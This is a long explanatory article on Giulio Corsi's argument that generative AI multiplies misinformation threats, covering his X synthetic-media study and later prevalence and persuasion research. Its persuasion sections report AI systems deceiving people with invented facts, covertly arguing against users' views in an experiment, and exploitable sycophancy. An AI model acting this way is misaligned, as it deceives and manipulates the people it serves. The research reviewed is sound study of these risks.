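# Giulio Corsi on generative AI's effects on online information ecosystems

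## Why Corsi calls generative AI a threat multiplier

Giulio Corsi, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studies how artificial intelligence affects what people read, share and believe online. Much of this work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Since 2023 Corsi has argued in talks and papers that generative AI is a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens the existing dangers of false information but is not a separate danger.

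The University of Cambridge describes Corsi as a Research Associate at its Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where he leads work on epistemic security (defined below). He has since also become a Senior Researcher at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, where he studies whether AI capabilities favour attack or defence, according to its *Our Team* page. He earlier worked on climate, and his doctoral thesis examined how online activism can counter false claims about climate change, according to *Dr Giulio Corsi*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. The Climate Social Science Network's *Giulio Corsi* page also lists a 2021 analysis of climate posts on the message board 4chan, two articles on climate denial written with Stella Levantesi, and a 2020 piece for The Conversation rebutting the claim that "global warming" had been rebranded as "climate change".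 People produced those falsehoods without AI, which fits Corsi's later view that AI did not create the problem.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the person sharing it intends. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, and a large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text to write and converse. An information ecosystem is the people, platforms and rules through which information is produced, spread, believed and corrected. Epistemic security is a society's ability to keep producing, finding and acting on reliable information. Corsi (2023), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Disinformation and Misinformation*, divided epistemic security into three parts: the generation of information, its circulation, and how people acquire it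 and form beliefs. The threat-multiplier argument starts with generation, and most of the objections to it concern the other two parts.

### The argument in the slides

Corsi first made the argument on 28 September 2023 to nuclear safety regulators meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and again in February 2024 for the World Institute for Nuclear Security. In the later version, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Disinformation and Misinformation in the Nuclear Context*, Corsi begins by acknowledging that disinformation has existed throughout human history.

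Corsi calls generative AI a threat multiplier because it changes how people produce false information. For centuries someone had to invent every false story, so human resources and speed limited how many there could be. Computing power is the main limit on a model's output. A propagandist who wanted five hundred versions of a rumour once needed a large team of writers, but can now generate them with a subscription to an AI service.

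According to Corsi, how much generative AI multiplies the threat depends largely on how accessible and capable the models are. He judged that both accessibility and capability had increased notably in the preceding months. Companies were selling generative models as consumer products, and the number of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, was rising. The slides illustrate the change in capability with pictures from four image generators, starting with DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and ending with DALL-E 3 in October 2023.

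Generative AI helps people who make false content in four ways. A model can produce more content than any group of people. It can also produce new content as a story changes, so a deceiver can exploit an event while it is still news. Each item costs very little to make. Finally, a model can tailor content to the preferences and vulnerabilities of individuals or groups, which Corsi calls "hyper-personalisation".

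Corsi warned that AI-generated disinformation "could quickly saturate information ecosystems with misleading content". Once false material circulates at scale, it is hard to correct, and people who believe it may respond badly in a crisis, grow more polarised or lose trust in institutions. Corsi then lists remedies, from watermarks to media literacy.

Slides are prompts for a speaker, so these give claims without full arguments. The most important gap is between the four gains and the word "saturate". Scale, speed, cost and personalisation are all advantages in making content, whereas saturation concerns how content circulates. It follows from the four gains only if a good part of what people make also gets seen, and the slides do not argue for that premise. Calling generative AI a threat multiplier also implies that the size of the danger depends on how much harm false information was doing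 before the models arrived.

### A nuclear emergency

Both audiences worked in nuclear safety or security, and Corsi's example was an accident or attack at a nuclear site. People in such an emergency must decide within hours whether to leave, shelter or stay put, and they need accurate information to do so. Someone hostile could use generative AI to flood them with false reports. Corsi expected at least three effects: people would trust information less, the authorities would find it harder to communicate, and the response would suffer as people struggled to tell truth from fiction. He thought the danger was greatest in an emergency during an international conflict, when somebody has a motive to manipulate the news. The 2023 version of the talk also mentioned delayed responses and harmful behaviour by the public.

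The example fits the term "threat multiplier" because the threat is older than the technology. The IAEA was already worried that online misinformation could lead people to ignore official safety advice when it called for research proposals due by June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. The agency had turned to AI by the time of Corsi's first talk, and *IAEA Research on AI Disruption of Emergency Response* (Kaiser, 2023) lists Corsi's two Cambridge centres among the researchers on the new project.

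Not everyone in that circle thinks volume is the main danger. *IGP at IAEA Technical Meeting 2025* (2025) reports that the Internet Governance Project's representative told a later IAEA meeting that disinformation gains influence by appearing to come from legitimate sources. With the Fukushima plant, propagandists had cited one another's false stories until the stories looked well attested. If that is right, one fabricated image passed on by a trusted person matters more than ten thousand from unknown accounts.

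A case from March 2026 fits both views. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, describe hundreds of AI-generated videos flooding X after the first Israeli and US strikes on Iran. One showed missiles falling on Tel Aviv, and Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared it as real. Corsi had warned of both the flood and its timing. Yet the clip's audience was in the tens of thousands, which is small for a large platform, and the episode is alarming because the clip fooled a former ambassador.

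### The qualification

In June 2024, Corsi, Marino and Wong published *The spread of synthetic media on X*, a study of AI-generated images and videos on the platform. They argue that better and more widespread AI media do not lead directly to a "misinformation nightmare", a phrase they take from a news article, because the threat also depends on the supply of and demand for misinformation, the public's resilience, and how existing distribution channels operate. They still use the term "threat multiplier", and say that existing threats "may be significantly worsened", particularly in susceptible areas such as wars and elections.

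This is much more careful than "saturate", but it isn't simply a retreat. The paper was submitted in December 2023, two months before the second talk, and the journal accepted it in April 2024. Either the caveat was in the original draft and the slides left it out, or it was added during review.

Corsi's later work with CARMA widens the framework further. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) names six elements that decide whether an AI system mostly threatens or protects a society, and uses disinformation as its worked example. It keeps capability and accessibility, and adds adaptability, the way developers release a model, the model's safeguards, and the social and political setting. The paper also describes an advantage for defenders that the slides had mostly left out: the breadth of knowledge that lets a model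 write convincing falsehoods can also help to detect them. Corsi and his co-authors still think attack is often easier, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than guarding against every possible attack. The six elements include public awareness, as part of the social setting, but not demand for falsehood or the limits of attention, on which the objection below relies heavily.

### The objection from demand and attention

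Three weeks after Corsi's first talk, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". Their commentary is a general response to claims they had collected from news articles, social media and scientific papers, and it does not list Corsi among its sources. The X paper, which appeared in the same journal the following year, does not cite the commentary. But the claims it examines are close to Corsi's, and it addresses them in three groups.

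On quantity, they hold that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Falsehood was already cheap to make, free to read and plentiful, and much of it went unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little of it, while a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with low trust in institutions, seeks it out. More supply would matter only if people were looking for falsehoods they could not find, and the authors see no sign of such people. Attention is also finite, so a new post can gain readers only by drawing them away from other posts.

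They also doubt that improving the quality of misinformation would make much difference. Photoshop has let people fake convincing pictures for decades, but deceivers often don't bother, perhaps because a polished fake can look less authentic. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also improve honest journalism. Drawing on earlier work by two of them, they calculate that because reliable content is so much more common, misinformation's appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.

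On personalisation, they reply that generative AI does not change the systems that deliver content to chosen users, so the cost of reaching people is still the main constraint. They add that studies of targeted political messages mostly find small effects, and that as of 2023 nobody had shown that AI could write more persuasive personalised content.

Corsi and colleagues concede much of this objection in the qualification they make in the X paper. The three factors they name (demand and supply, public resilience and the channels of distribution) are roughly the points the objection is based on. The remaining dispute is about the size of the effects. Simon, Altay and Mercier expect modest effects at best, whereas Corsi and colleagues think the worsening may be significant in certain areas.

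The objection that supply already meets demand barely applies to speed, one of Corsi's four gains. It is strong for long-running subjects such as vaccines or immigration, where a believer has years of material to choose from. It is weaker in the first hours of a disaster, when people want information and nobody has yet made anything about it. The commentary partly answers this by noting that deceivers get by with old pictures taken out of context. It also acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effect elsewhere could be larger.

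An example with invented numbers illustrates the point in dispute. Suppose a platform's users view posts a fixed total of 10 million times a day. Of 1,000 false posts, 100 catch on and get 2,000 views each, and the other 900 get one view each. Generative AI then raises the number of false posts to 10,000.

| Invented case | False posts | Views of false posts | Share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|
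| Before | 1,000 | 200,900 | 2.0% |
| None of the new posts catches on | 10,000 | 209,900 | 2.1% |
| One new post in 100 catches on | 10,000 | 389,810 | 3.9% |
| New posts do as well as the old ones | 10,000 | 2,009,000 | 20.1% |

In the second row, ten times as many posts raise exposure by barely 5%, which is the outcome Simon, Altay and Mercier expect. But fixed attention does not guarantee this outcome. Total attention is also fixed in the last row, yet false posts take a fifth of it, which begins to look like saturation. The result depends on how many of the new posts find an audience, and even a success rate a tenth of the old one nearly doubles exposure. Better quality, quicker timing and closer tailoring can all raise that rate, so it is a little misleading to dismiss concerns about quantity, quality and personalisation separately.

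### The dispute since 2023

Two of the three critics, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) found that the predicted large effects did not happen, and that traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more. Simon and Altay cite the long record of failed mass persuasion. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertising in the 2024 US presidential race, for instance, yet careful experiments keep finding that political advertising persuades few people. This is good evidence about voting, where people have loyalties they formed years before, but weaker evidence about a nuclear emergency, where hardly anyone has a settled opinion on whether to evacuate.

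Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the feared catastrophe did not occur in 2024 but are less calm about what follows, writing that this "should not be mistaken for stability". The 2023 commentary is now out of date on persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, showed that language models can talk people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them. Their participants had agreed to the conversation, however, so the study did not test whether the models could reach an audience.

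The supply of fakes has grown. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote that fact-checkers struggled less with deepfakes than with crude edits and pictures out of context. By October 2026, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity examined. That figure counts the items that came to its checkers and doesn't measure how many people saw them.

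## How much AI-generated media Corsi found on X

In their 2024 study of X, Corsi and colleagues found roughly 560 AI-generated posts between December 2022 and September 2023, which together received more than 1.5 billion views. A view is one display of a post on a screen, whether or not the viewer believes it. The AI-generated posts were a tiny fraction of all the posts that X's users annotated in the same months.

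### How the authors found the posts

Nobody had a dependable way to detect AI-generated media across a whole platform, so Corsi and his co-authors relied on the judgement of X's users in Community Notes, a programme in which users write notes that correct a post or add context, and rate each other's notes. X publishes the data, and the study starts in the month the programme opened worldwide.

Corsi and his co-authors searched the text of the notes for terms such as "deepfake", "synthetic image" and "AI-generated media". They left out strings that mark openly labelled work, such as the hashtag #aiart, because they wanted cases where a missing label might mislead people. For each post that a matching note referred to, a program saved the text, views, reposts, likes and bookmarks, along with the account's follower count. This produced 682 posts. They knew this was only a small part of the synthetic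 media on X, but preferred an accurate sample to a larger one.

They then went through the 682 posts by hand. 89 had disappeared, 13 had media that was not synthetic, 9 had no media and 7 lacked data. For the rest, they recorded whether the post contained an image or a video, whether it was political, and whether the account had a verification tick.

All three authors coded the same 30 posts to check that they were applying the same standards. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The scores were 0.79 for type of media, 0.80 for verification and 0.89 for political content. These scores are good, but the test was small and didn't measure agreement on whether the media came from an AI, which is the judgement the study depends on most. The coders followed the consensus of the notes for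 that judgement, according to the *Annotation codebook appendix* (2024). If the people writing notes mistook a real photograph for a fake, the coders could repeat the mistake.

### What they found

AI-generated media peaked in March 2023 at over 0.6% of the posts with notes. That was 393% more than in February, which implies a February share of roughly 0.12%. The share then fell, and it stayed near 0.2% from June to September.

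Monthly views also peaked in March, at over 300 million. They dropped in April and then rose month by month, although the share of AI-generated posts did not. Corsi and colleagues explain that Community Notes was growing, so users were annotating more AI-generated posts even while these made up a smaller share of the total. Because some of the later rise in views reflects this growth, it is weak evidence that AI-generated media was spreading on X.

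The three most viewed images account for nearly 14% of the 1.5 billion views. They were a picture of Elon Musk (77 million views), an imaginary Netflix-themed restaurant (69 million) and a group of cats arranged to hide a message (61.7 million).

Images made up 76.4% of the sample and videos 23.6%. Most posts (59.3%) were non-political, but 58.2% of the videos were political, including a deepfake of Joe Biden announcing a military draft. Corsi and his co-authors conclude that video is more likely than images to become a political weapon. But because images were more common overall, these percentages imply about twice as many political images as political videos (27% of the sample against 14%).

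To measure virality, Corsi and his co-authors divided each post's views by the account's followers, and called a post viral if this ratio was at least ten times the sample median. If the median post got two views per follower, a post from an account with 100 followers would count as viral at 2,000 views, while one from an account with 10 million followers would need 200 million. The measure captures how far a post travelled beyond its author's audience, and it favours small accounts. The most viral post, a picture of the video-game character Princess Peach playing golf, had 9.1 million views and a ratio 5,687 times the median.

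Corsi and his co-authors write that non-political posts and images were "significantly more likely to achieve virality", but their percentages only weakly support this. Non-political posts made up 64% of viral posts and 59.3% of all posts, which makes them about 1.2 times as likely as political posts to go viral. Images made up 77% of viral posts and 76.4% of all posts. Political posts had higher median views than non-political ones, and videos had higher median views than images.

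X had begun to sell its verification tick, and 57% of the users who shared synthetic media had one. Their median views were 744% higher than those of unverified users, but dividing views by followers shrank the gap to 20%. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having more followers, though the coders checked for ticks when they inspected the profiles, so some users may have bought theirs after posting. In a later study of a much larger set of misleading posts, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) accounted for followers, account age and type of media, and still found that verified accounts got considerably more views, though fewer likes and reposts.

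### Figures that do not agree

The sample size is 556 in the paper's summary and 566 in its methods, but subtracting the stated exclusions from 682 leaves 564. These differences are too small to change any finding. The summary also describes the 0.2% as a share of all notes, but the findings describe it as a share of posts, and one post can have several notes.

The non-political share is a more serious problem because the paper gives it as 77% in the discussion but 59.3% in the findings. The lower figure is more reliable, since the findings also give the political share as 40.7%, and the two add up to 100%. The 77% may be a mistake, because the findings give the same number for the share of images among viral posts. A reader who saw only the discussion would think political content was about half as common as the findings report.

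The paper also describes 14% of its data as malicious, although the authors say they used no explicit measure of harm, and the codebook has no category for malice, satire or harm. The 14% is likely the share of political videos (0.236 × 0.582 = 0.137), although this is an inference that the paper does not state. The figure appears in a sentence about deepfake videos and audio clips of politicians, and the codebook counts audio as video, so the match is probably not a coincidence. If so, the figure includes any satirical clip that mentions a politician and leaves out every image, even the faked pictures of Donald Trump's arrest. The statement that most of the media was harmless is also the authors' impression.

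The journal lists the article by Corsi and colleagues without a correction. They deposited their replication data on the Harvard Dataverse, so a recount could settle how large the sample was and what share was political.

### What the design leaves open

The 0.2% is a share of posts with notes and cannot be converted into a share of all posts on X, because users write notes on posts they have seen and think need correcting. Those posts are a small and unusual part of the platform.

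The count leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and the best fakes are the most likely to go unnoticed. The keyword search also missed some fakes that users did catch. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that about 40% of notes on AI-generated images never mention AI explicitly, because the writer cites other evidence, such as a satellite photograph that contradicts the picture. If the notes of 2023 were similar, the true share would have been closer to 0.3% than 0.2%.

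The study also does not establish whether anyone was deceived. It did not survey viewers, and it counts a view of a cat picture with a hidden message the same as a view of a faked arrest.

Corsi and his coauthors attribute the March spike largely to Midjourney V5, an image generator released on 15 March 2023. Within days, people used it to make the Trump pictures and a famous image of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. The timing fits, but Trump's possible arrest was also a major story that month, and one spike is not enough to separate the tool's effect from that of the news. Later data make the explanation more plausible, though they are still only correlations. Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes on AI images surged again when OpenAI gave free users its GPT-4o image generator in April 2025, and that notes on AI videos surged after the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

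### Later counts

Later studies report shares from about 1% to 16%, and much of the variation comes from their different denominators. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reports that, in the same Community Notes data, a little over 1% of more than 300,000 notes from roughly the year after ChatGPT's launch mentioned AI-related terms. That is about five times the share that Corsi and colleagues settled on, but it counts notes that mention AI, whereas Corsi and colleagues counted posts whose media they had checked. Their choice of search terms probably explains some of the gap too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) reported from Community Notes data that fact-checks of AI images were increasing by 130% per month, but this is a growth rate, not a share, and the total number of notes was also rising.

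Drolsbach and Pröllochs used a language model to classify 91,452 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, all with notes that other users had rated helpful. Based on the notes, the model classified 4,577 posts, or 5%, as containing AI-generated content. Some of the increase over Corsi's 0.2% may be real growth, but a model that processes whole notes will also catch cases that a keyword search misses. The 5% is itself uncertain. Three research assistants checked 400 of the posts and judged about 75% of those in the AI group to be AI-generated, but also 22% of the others. They agreed only moderately with one another, so some of their judgements were surely wrong. But the non-AI group is nineteen times larger, so even a small error rate there would change the total considerably.

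Chrysidis and colleagues looked only at notes about images and videos, from January 2021 to January 2026. They combined keywords with a model that took the post, the note and any images as input. For posts with only a video, the model had only the text. According to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*, AI had generated 10,785 of 66,135 image entries (16.3%) and 11,060 of 86,131 video entries (12.8%). These percentages look far higher than Corsi's because the denominator excludes all notes about text. The same entries equal about 1.2% of all 1.8 million notes that labeled a post misleading, which is probably too low because the researchers had to drop deleted posts. Real images and videos with false captions were still the largest group, at 60% of the image entries and 76% of the video entries.

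Two studies ran detectors over ordinary posts instead of using Community Notes. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Synthetic politics*, examined about 2.5 million images from posts about the US election between July and September 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify each image as AI-generated or not. This produced a usable result for 90.5% of the images, and 12.33% of those were classified as AI-generated. That figure includes jokes and obvious artwork, so it is not a rate of misinformation. About 10% of the users who shared AI images were responsible for 80% of those images.

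The 12% depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong, because most of the images it sees are real:

flagged share = (hit rate × true share) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true share))

GPT-4o scored 0.96 out of 1 in the paper's test, which used equal numbers of real and AI-generated images. If this means that it catches 96% of AI images and wrongly flags 4% of real ones, a flagged share of 12.33% implies a true share of about 9%. Images from X may be harder than the test images. When Chrysidis and colleagues tried another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, on images from Community Notes, it caught 55% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of the real images. At that rate, a detector would flag 15% of a collection containing no AI images, which is more than the share flagged here. GPT-4o may well do better, but confirming the 12% figure requires testing it on the election images themselves.

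Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, did run that kind of test. They trained their own detector and checked it on images from the posts they were studying, where it recognised 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. It flagged 7.9% of the images on X in the days around the vote. By the formula above, the true share would be about 9%. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, and some flagged images were as trivial as an edited logo.

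In the most recent count, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for keywords on risky subjects and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They classed 43 (11%) as deepfakes, here meaning realistic fakes that could pass as authentic, and they warn that the 11% is not a rate for any whole platform.

| Study | Period | Denominator | AI-generated share |
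|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | June–September 2023 | Posts on X with a Community Note | About 0.2% |
| Brookings | About a year after ChatGPT's launch | Over 300,000 Community Notes | Just over 1% mention AI |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | January 2023–January 2025 | 91,452 misleading posts with helpful notes | 5% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | January 2021–January 2026 | 66,135 image entries; 86,131 video entries | 16.3%; 12.8% |
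| Chen and colleagues | July–September 2024 | About 2.2 million images in US election posts on X | 12.3% |
| Livernoche and colleagues | 24–29 April 2025 | Images in Canadian election posts on X | 7.9% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August–September 2026 | 400 posts on risky subjects, four platforms | 11% |

Each row in the table has a different denominator, so the table cannot show change over time. The best evidence of growth comes from a single dataset, in which Chrysidis and colleagues found that the monthly number of notes on AI-generated images and videos rose steadily while the number on edited media stayed fairly flat.

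Production has grown to a much larger scale. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that the main video generators produce about 6.2 billion videos a year, including about 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine. Most of these videos may never reach a public feed.

### Whether AI-generated posts spread further

Corsi's study includes only AI-generated posts, so it cannot compare them with others. Two of the later studies made that comparison using Community Notes, and both found that AI-generated posts did better. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-generated posts got about 10% more views and 34% more likes than other misleading posts, after allowing for followers, type of media and the month. The paper's summary attributes the AI-generated posts to smaller accounts, but its results show that these accounts had more followers on average, about 951,000 against 586,000 for the accounts behind the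 other posts.

Chrysidis and colleagues defined a viral post as one in the top 1% of its month for likes, reposts and replies combined. They divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a score of 1 means that the category's posts go viral at the same rate as posts overall. AI-generated images scored 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, while real pictures with false captions scored 0.91. Likes accounted for most of the AI-generated media's advantage, and the falsely captioned pictures drew relatively more replies and reposts.

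Livernoche and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI-generated images made up 7.9% of the images in their X sample but drew 0.52% of the views, with politically harmful ones drawing 0.12%. On average, a post with an AI-generated image therefore got about a sixteenth as many views as a post with any other image.

The results are compatible because the studies started from different posts. People rarely write notes on posts that nobody sees, so Community Notes mostly covers posts that already have an audience. The Canadian sample included election images from any account with at least 100 followers, and most such posts get little attention. Most AI-generated posts seem to go unnoticed, while the few that get noticed seem to do somewhat better than other falsehoods that get noticed. For one week of one election, this is close to what Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted, which was many more fakes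 but very little more exposure.

Some fakes, however, got far more views than average. In the Canadian data, realistic fabricated images were rare but got more views than most other kinds of political fake, and Livernoche and colleagues worry more about a few credible fabrications than about a large number of fakes. Among the deepfakes whose view counts Rijsbosch and colleagues could see, the median was 160,000 views and the mean was 8 million, so a few posts got most of the views.

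## What AI-generated content does to beliefs and trust

In the X paper, Corsi and colleagues suggest that realistic synthetic media could harm the public through deception or loss of trust. People may believe false content and make worse decisions because of it, or they may grow sceptical of images and recordings in general and stop believing genuine ones.

### Two opposite mistakes

A fake deceives people only if it is convincing. Corsi and his co-authors give two examples: the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket, which they say fooled thousands of users, and an October 2023 audio clip in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition, seemed to abuse his staff. But people can lose trust in real content even if no fake has fooled them. Someone who has seen many AI pictures, or only heard about them, may decide that any picture could be artificial and reject a real photograph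 of a flood or a massacre. A politician can then exploit that doubt by calling a real but damaging recording fake.

These mistakes are opposites, so reducing one can increase the other. In a made-up example, three people each see 100 images, 90 genuine and 10 fake.

| Invented viewer | Genuine images believed | Fakes believed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 15 |
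| Suspicious | 54 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 38 |
| Skilled | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 11 |

The suspicious viewer falls for a third as many fakes as the trusting one but makes more than twice as many mistakes overall, because most of the images are genuine. In a survey that covered only fakes, the suspicious and skilled viewers would score equally well. Both kinds of mistake can also rise together, for instance if people believe fakes that flatter their side and reject genuine pictures that embarrass it.

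Corsi and colleagues measured neither effect. They introduce both as hypotheses, but later write that growing exposure to synthetic media, "even in its less harmful forms", poses a "clear risk" to public trust in media. Their data cannot show that the risk is clear. The claim also changes how to read their main finding. If harmless pictures erode trust, the jokes that make up much of the sample are part of the problem, though the paper elsewhere treats them as reassuring. The idea needs separate evidence, but it is plausible, since someone who laughs at an AI-generated picture of the Pope in a jacket also learns that anyone can now make a convincing photograph of him.

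### The persuasion argument in *Foundational Challenges*

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about text in section 4.2.1, on misinformation and manipulation. The paper is a research agenda with 42 authors and lists Corsi in an advisory role. It does not name who wrote that section, so the argument is attributed here to the paper rather than to Corsi personally.

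Earlier studies had found that language models could write deceptive stories about as persuasive as those people write, at much lower cost. Researchers had also found language models being used in malicious botnets, which are networks of automated accounts that post coordinated messages. None of these findings measures a change in public opinion.

The claims about personalisation, one of the four gains in Corsi's slides, are conjectures. Models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear, and Anwar and colleagues write that it is "not hard to imagine" somebody exploiting this. A propagandist could tailor falsehoods to individuals, manipulate opinion at scale, and perhaps deepen social divisions and weaken trust in reliable sources.

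The argument from sycophancy to manipulation is weak, because a model that agrees with what users already think hasn't shown that it can change their minds. Sycophancy might still harden their existing beliefs, which could well divide a society further.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the scale and effectiveness of such campaigns need further research. In research question 145, they ask whether researchers can develop a "calibrated understanding" of how current and future models could amplify misinformation campaigns, and how much human expertise it takes to produce targeted misinformation with a model. They also point out that a fake sexual image can injure the person it depicts even when every viewer knows it is fake, a harm that involves neither deception nor distrust.

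### Persuasion in conversation

The finding that models persuade about as well as people was reasonable when Anwar and colleagues cited it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a later pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that also found the two roughly equal on average, but newer models do better.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with either a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants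 could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

The models' advantage came mostly from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

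A model can deceive people with invented facts while losing little persuasiveness. Costello and colleagues, who had participants discuss a conspiracy theory with a model, found some limits to this. A later correction reversed the false belief, and instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, almost always refused to promote them.

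Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

All these participants knew they were in a conversation about a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

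Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The experiment shows that a strong effect in an arranged conversation can almost vanish when people talk about whatever they like. It doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weaker, because the covert chatbot also had to wait for its topic to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

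### Whether personalisation adds anything

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of personalisation, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. More than 42,000 British adults talked to one or more of 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations by giving a model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, by training models on conversations labelled with personal and political details, or by using those details to pick the reply that a second model predicted would persuade that person most.

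Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The gain from personalisation is probably real, but it is about a fifth as large as the gain from that instruction.

Results from smaller studies are mixed on whether personalisation helps. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised written appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A propagandist with poor data could therefore do worse by personalising than by using generic messages, a possibility that the conjecture in *Foundational Challenges* omits.

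These results weaken the case that "hyper-personalisation" makes content more convincing, at least for political arguments. The political experiments tested whether a model could argue better for a position when it knew its audience. They didn't test whether personal data can make a false claim more credible or relevant, as when a scammer knows the name of someone's bank or a propagandist knows which town a person would have to evacuate.

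The same study also addresses the second half of research question 145, on expertise. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. The researchers also had a small model that anyone can download use a predictor of persuasiveness to choose among several candidate replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Producing a persuasive argument therefore takes little skill, and refusals by commercial models such as GPT-5.2 do not stop someone who runs a model privately.

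Whether AI persuasion widens or narrows social divisions depends on what the operator wants. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had chatbots try to bring Americans closer together on the Ukraine war and immigration. In the first of two trials, they reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. Models can evidently shift people's views on divisive subjects, so an operator might also be able to widen divisions, but Walter's trials did not test that.

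### Why a conversation is not a feed

Most of the false content that Corsi studies reaches people as posts in a feed, and the persuasion experiments provide little evidence about those. The most obvious difference is that a model in conversation can answer objections. To measure what conversation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants in the 2025 study read a 200-word AI-written message instead. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model (2.9 points) and 52% more persuasive with another (3.6 points). These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of conversation.

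Seven points is still far more than anyone should expect from a post, because the participants had agreed to take part and the researchers put the message in front of them. A person scrolling through a feed may give a post one second, or none. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. If only one in a hundred people who scroll past a post read it as carefully as a survey participant would, a 7-point effect among those readers becomes 0.07 points across everyone who scrolled past.

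Getting people to receive a message also accounts for much of the cost of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods. The saving is useful but small, given that the technology makes the words themselves almost free. Simon, one of the three critics from 2023, now accepts that models persuade well and argues that winning someone's attention is harder.

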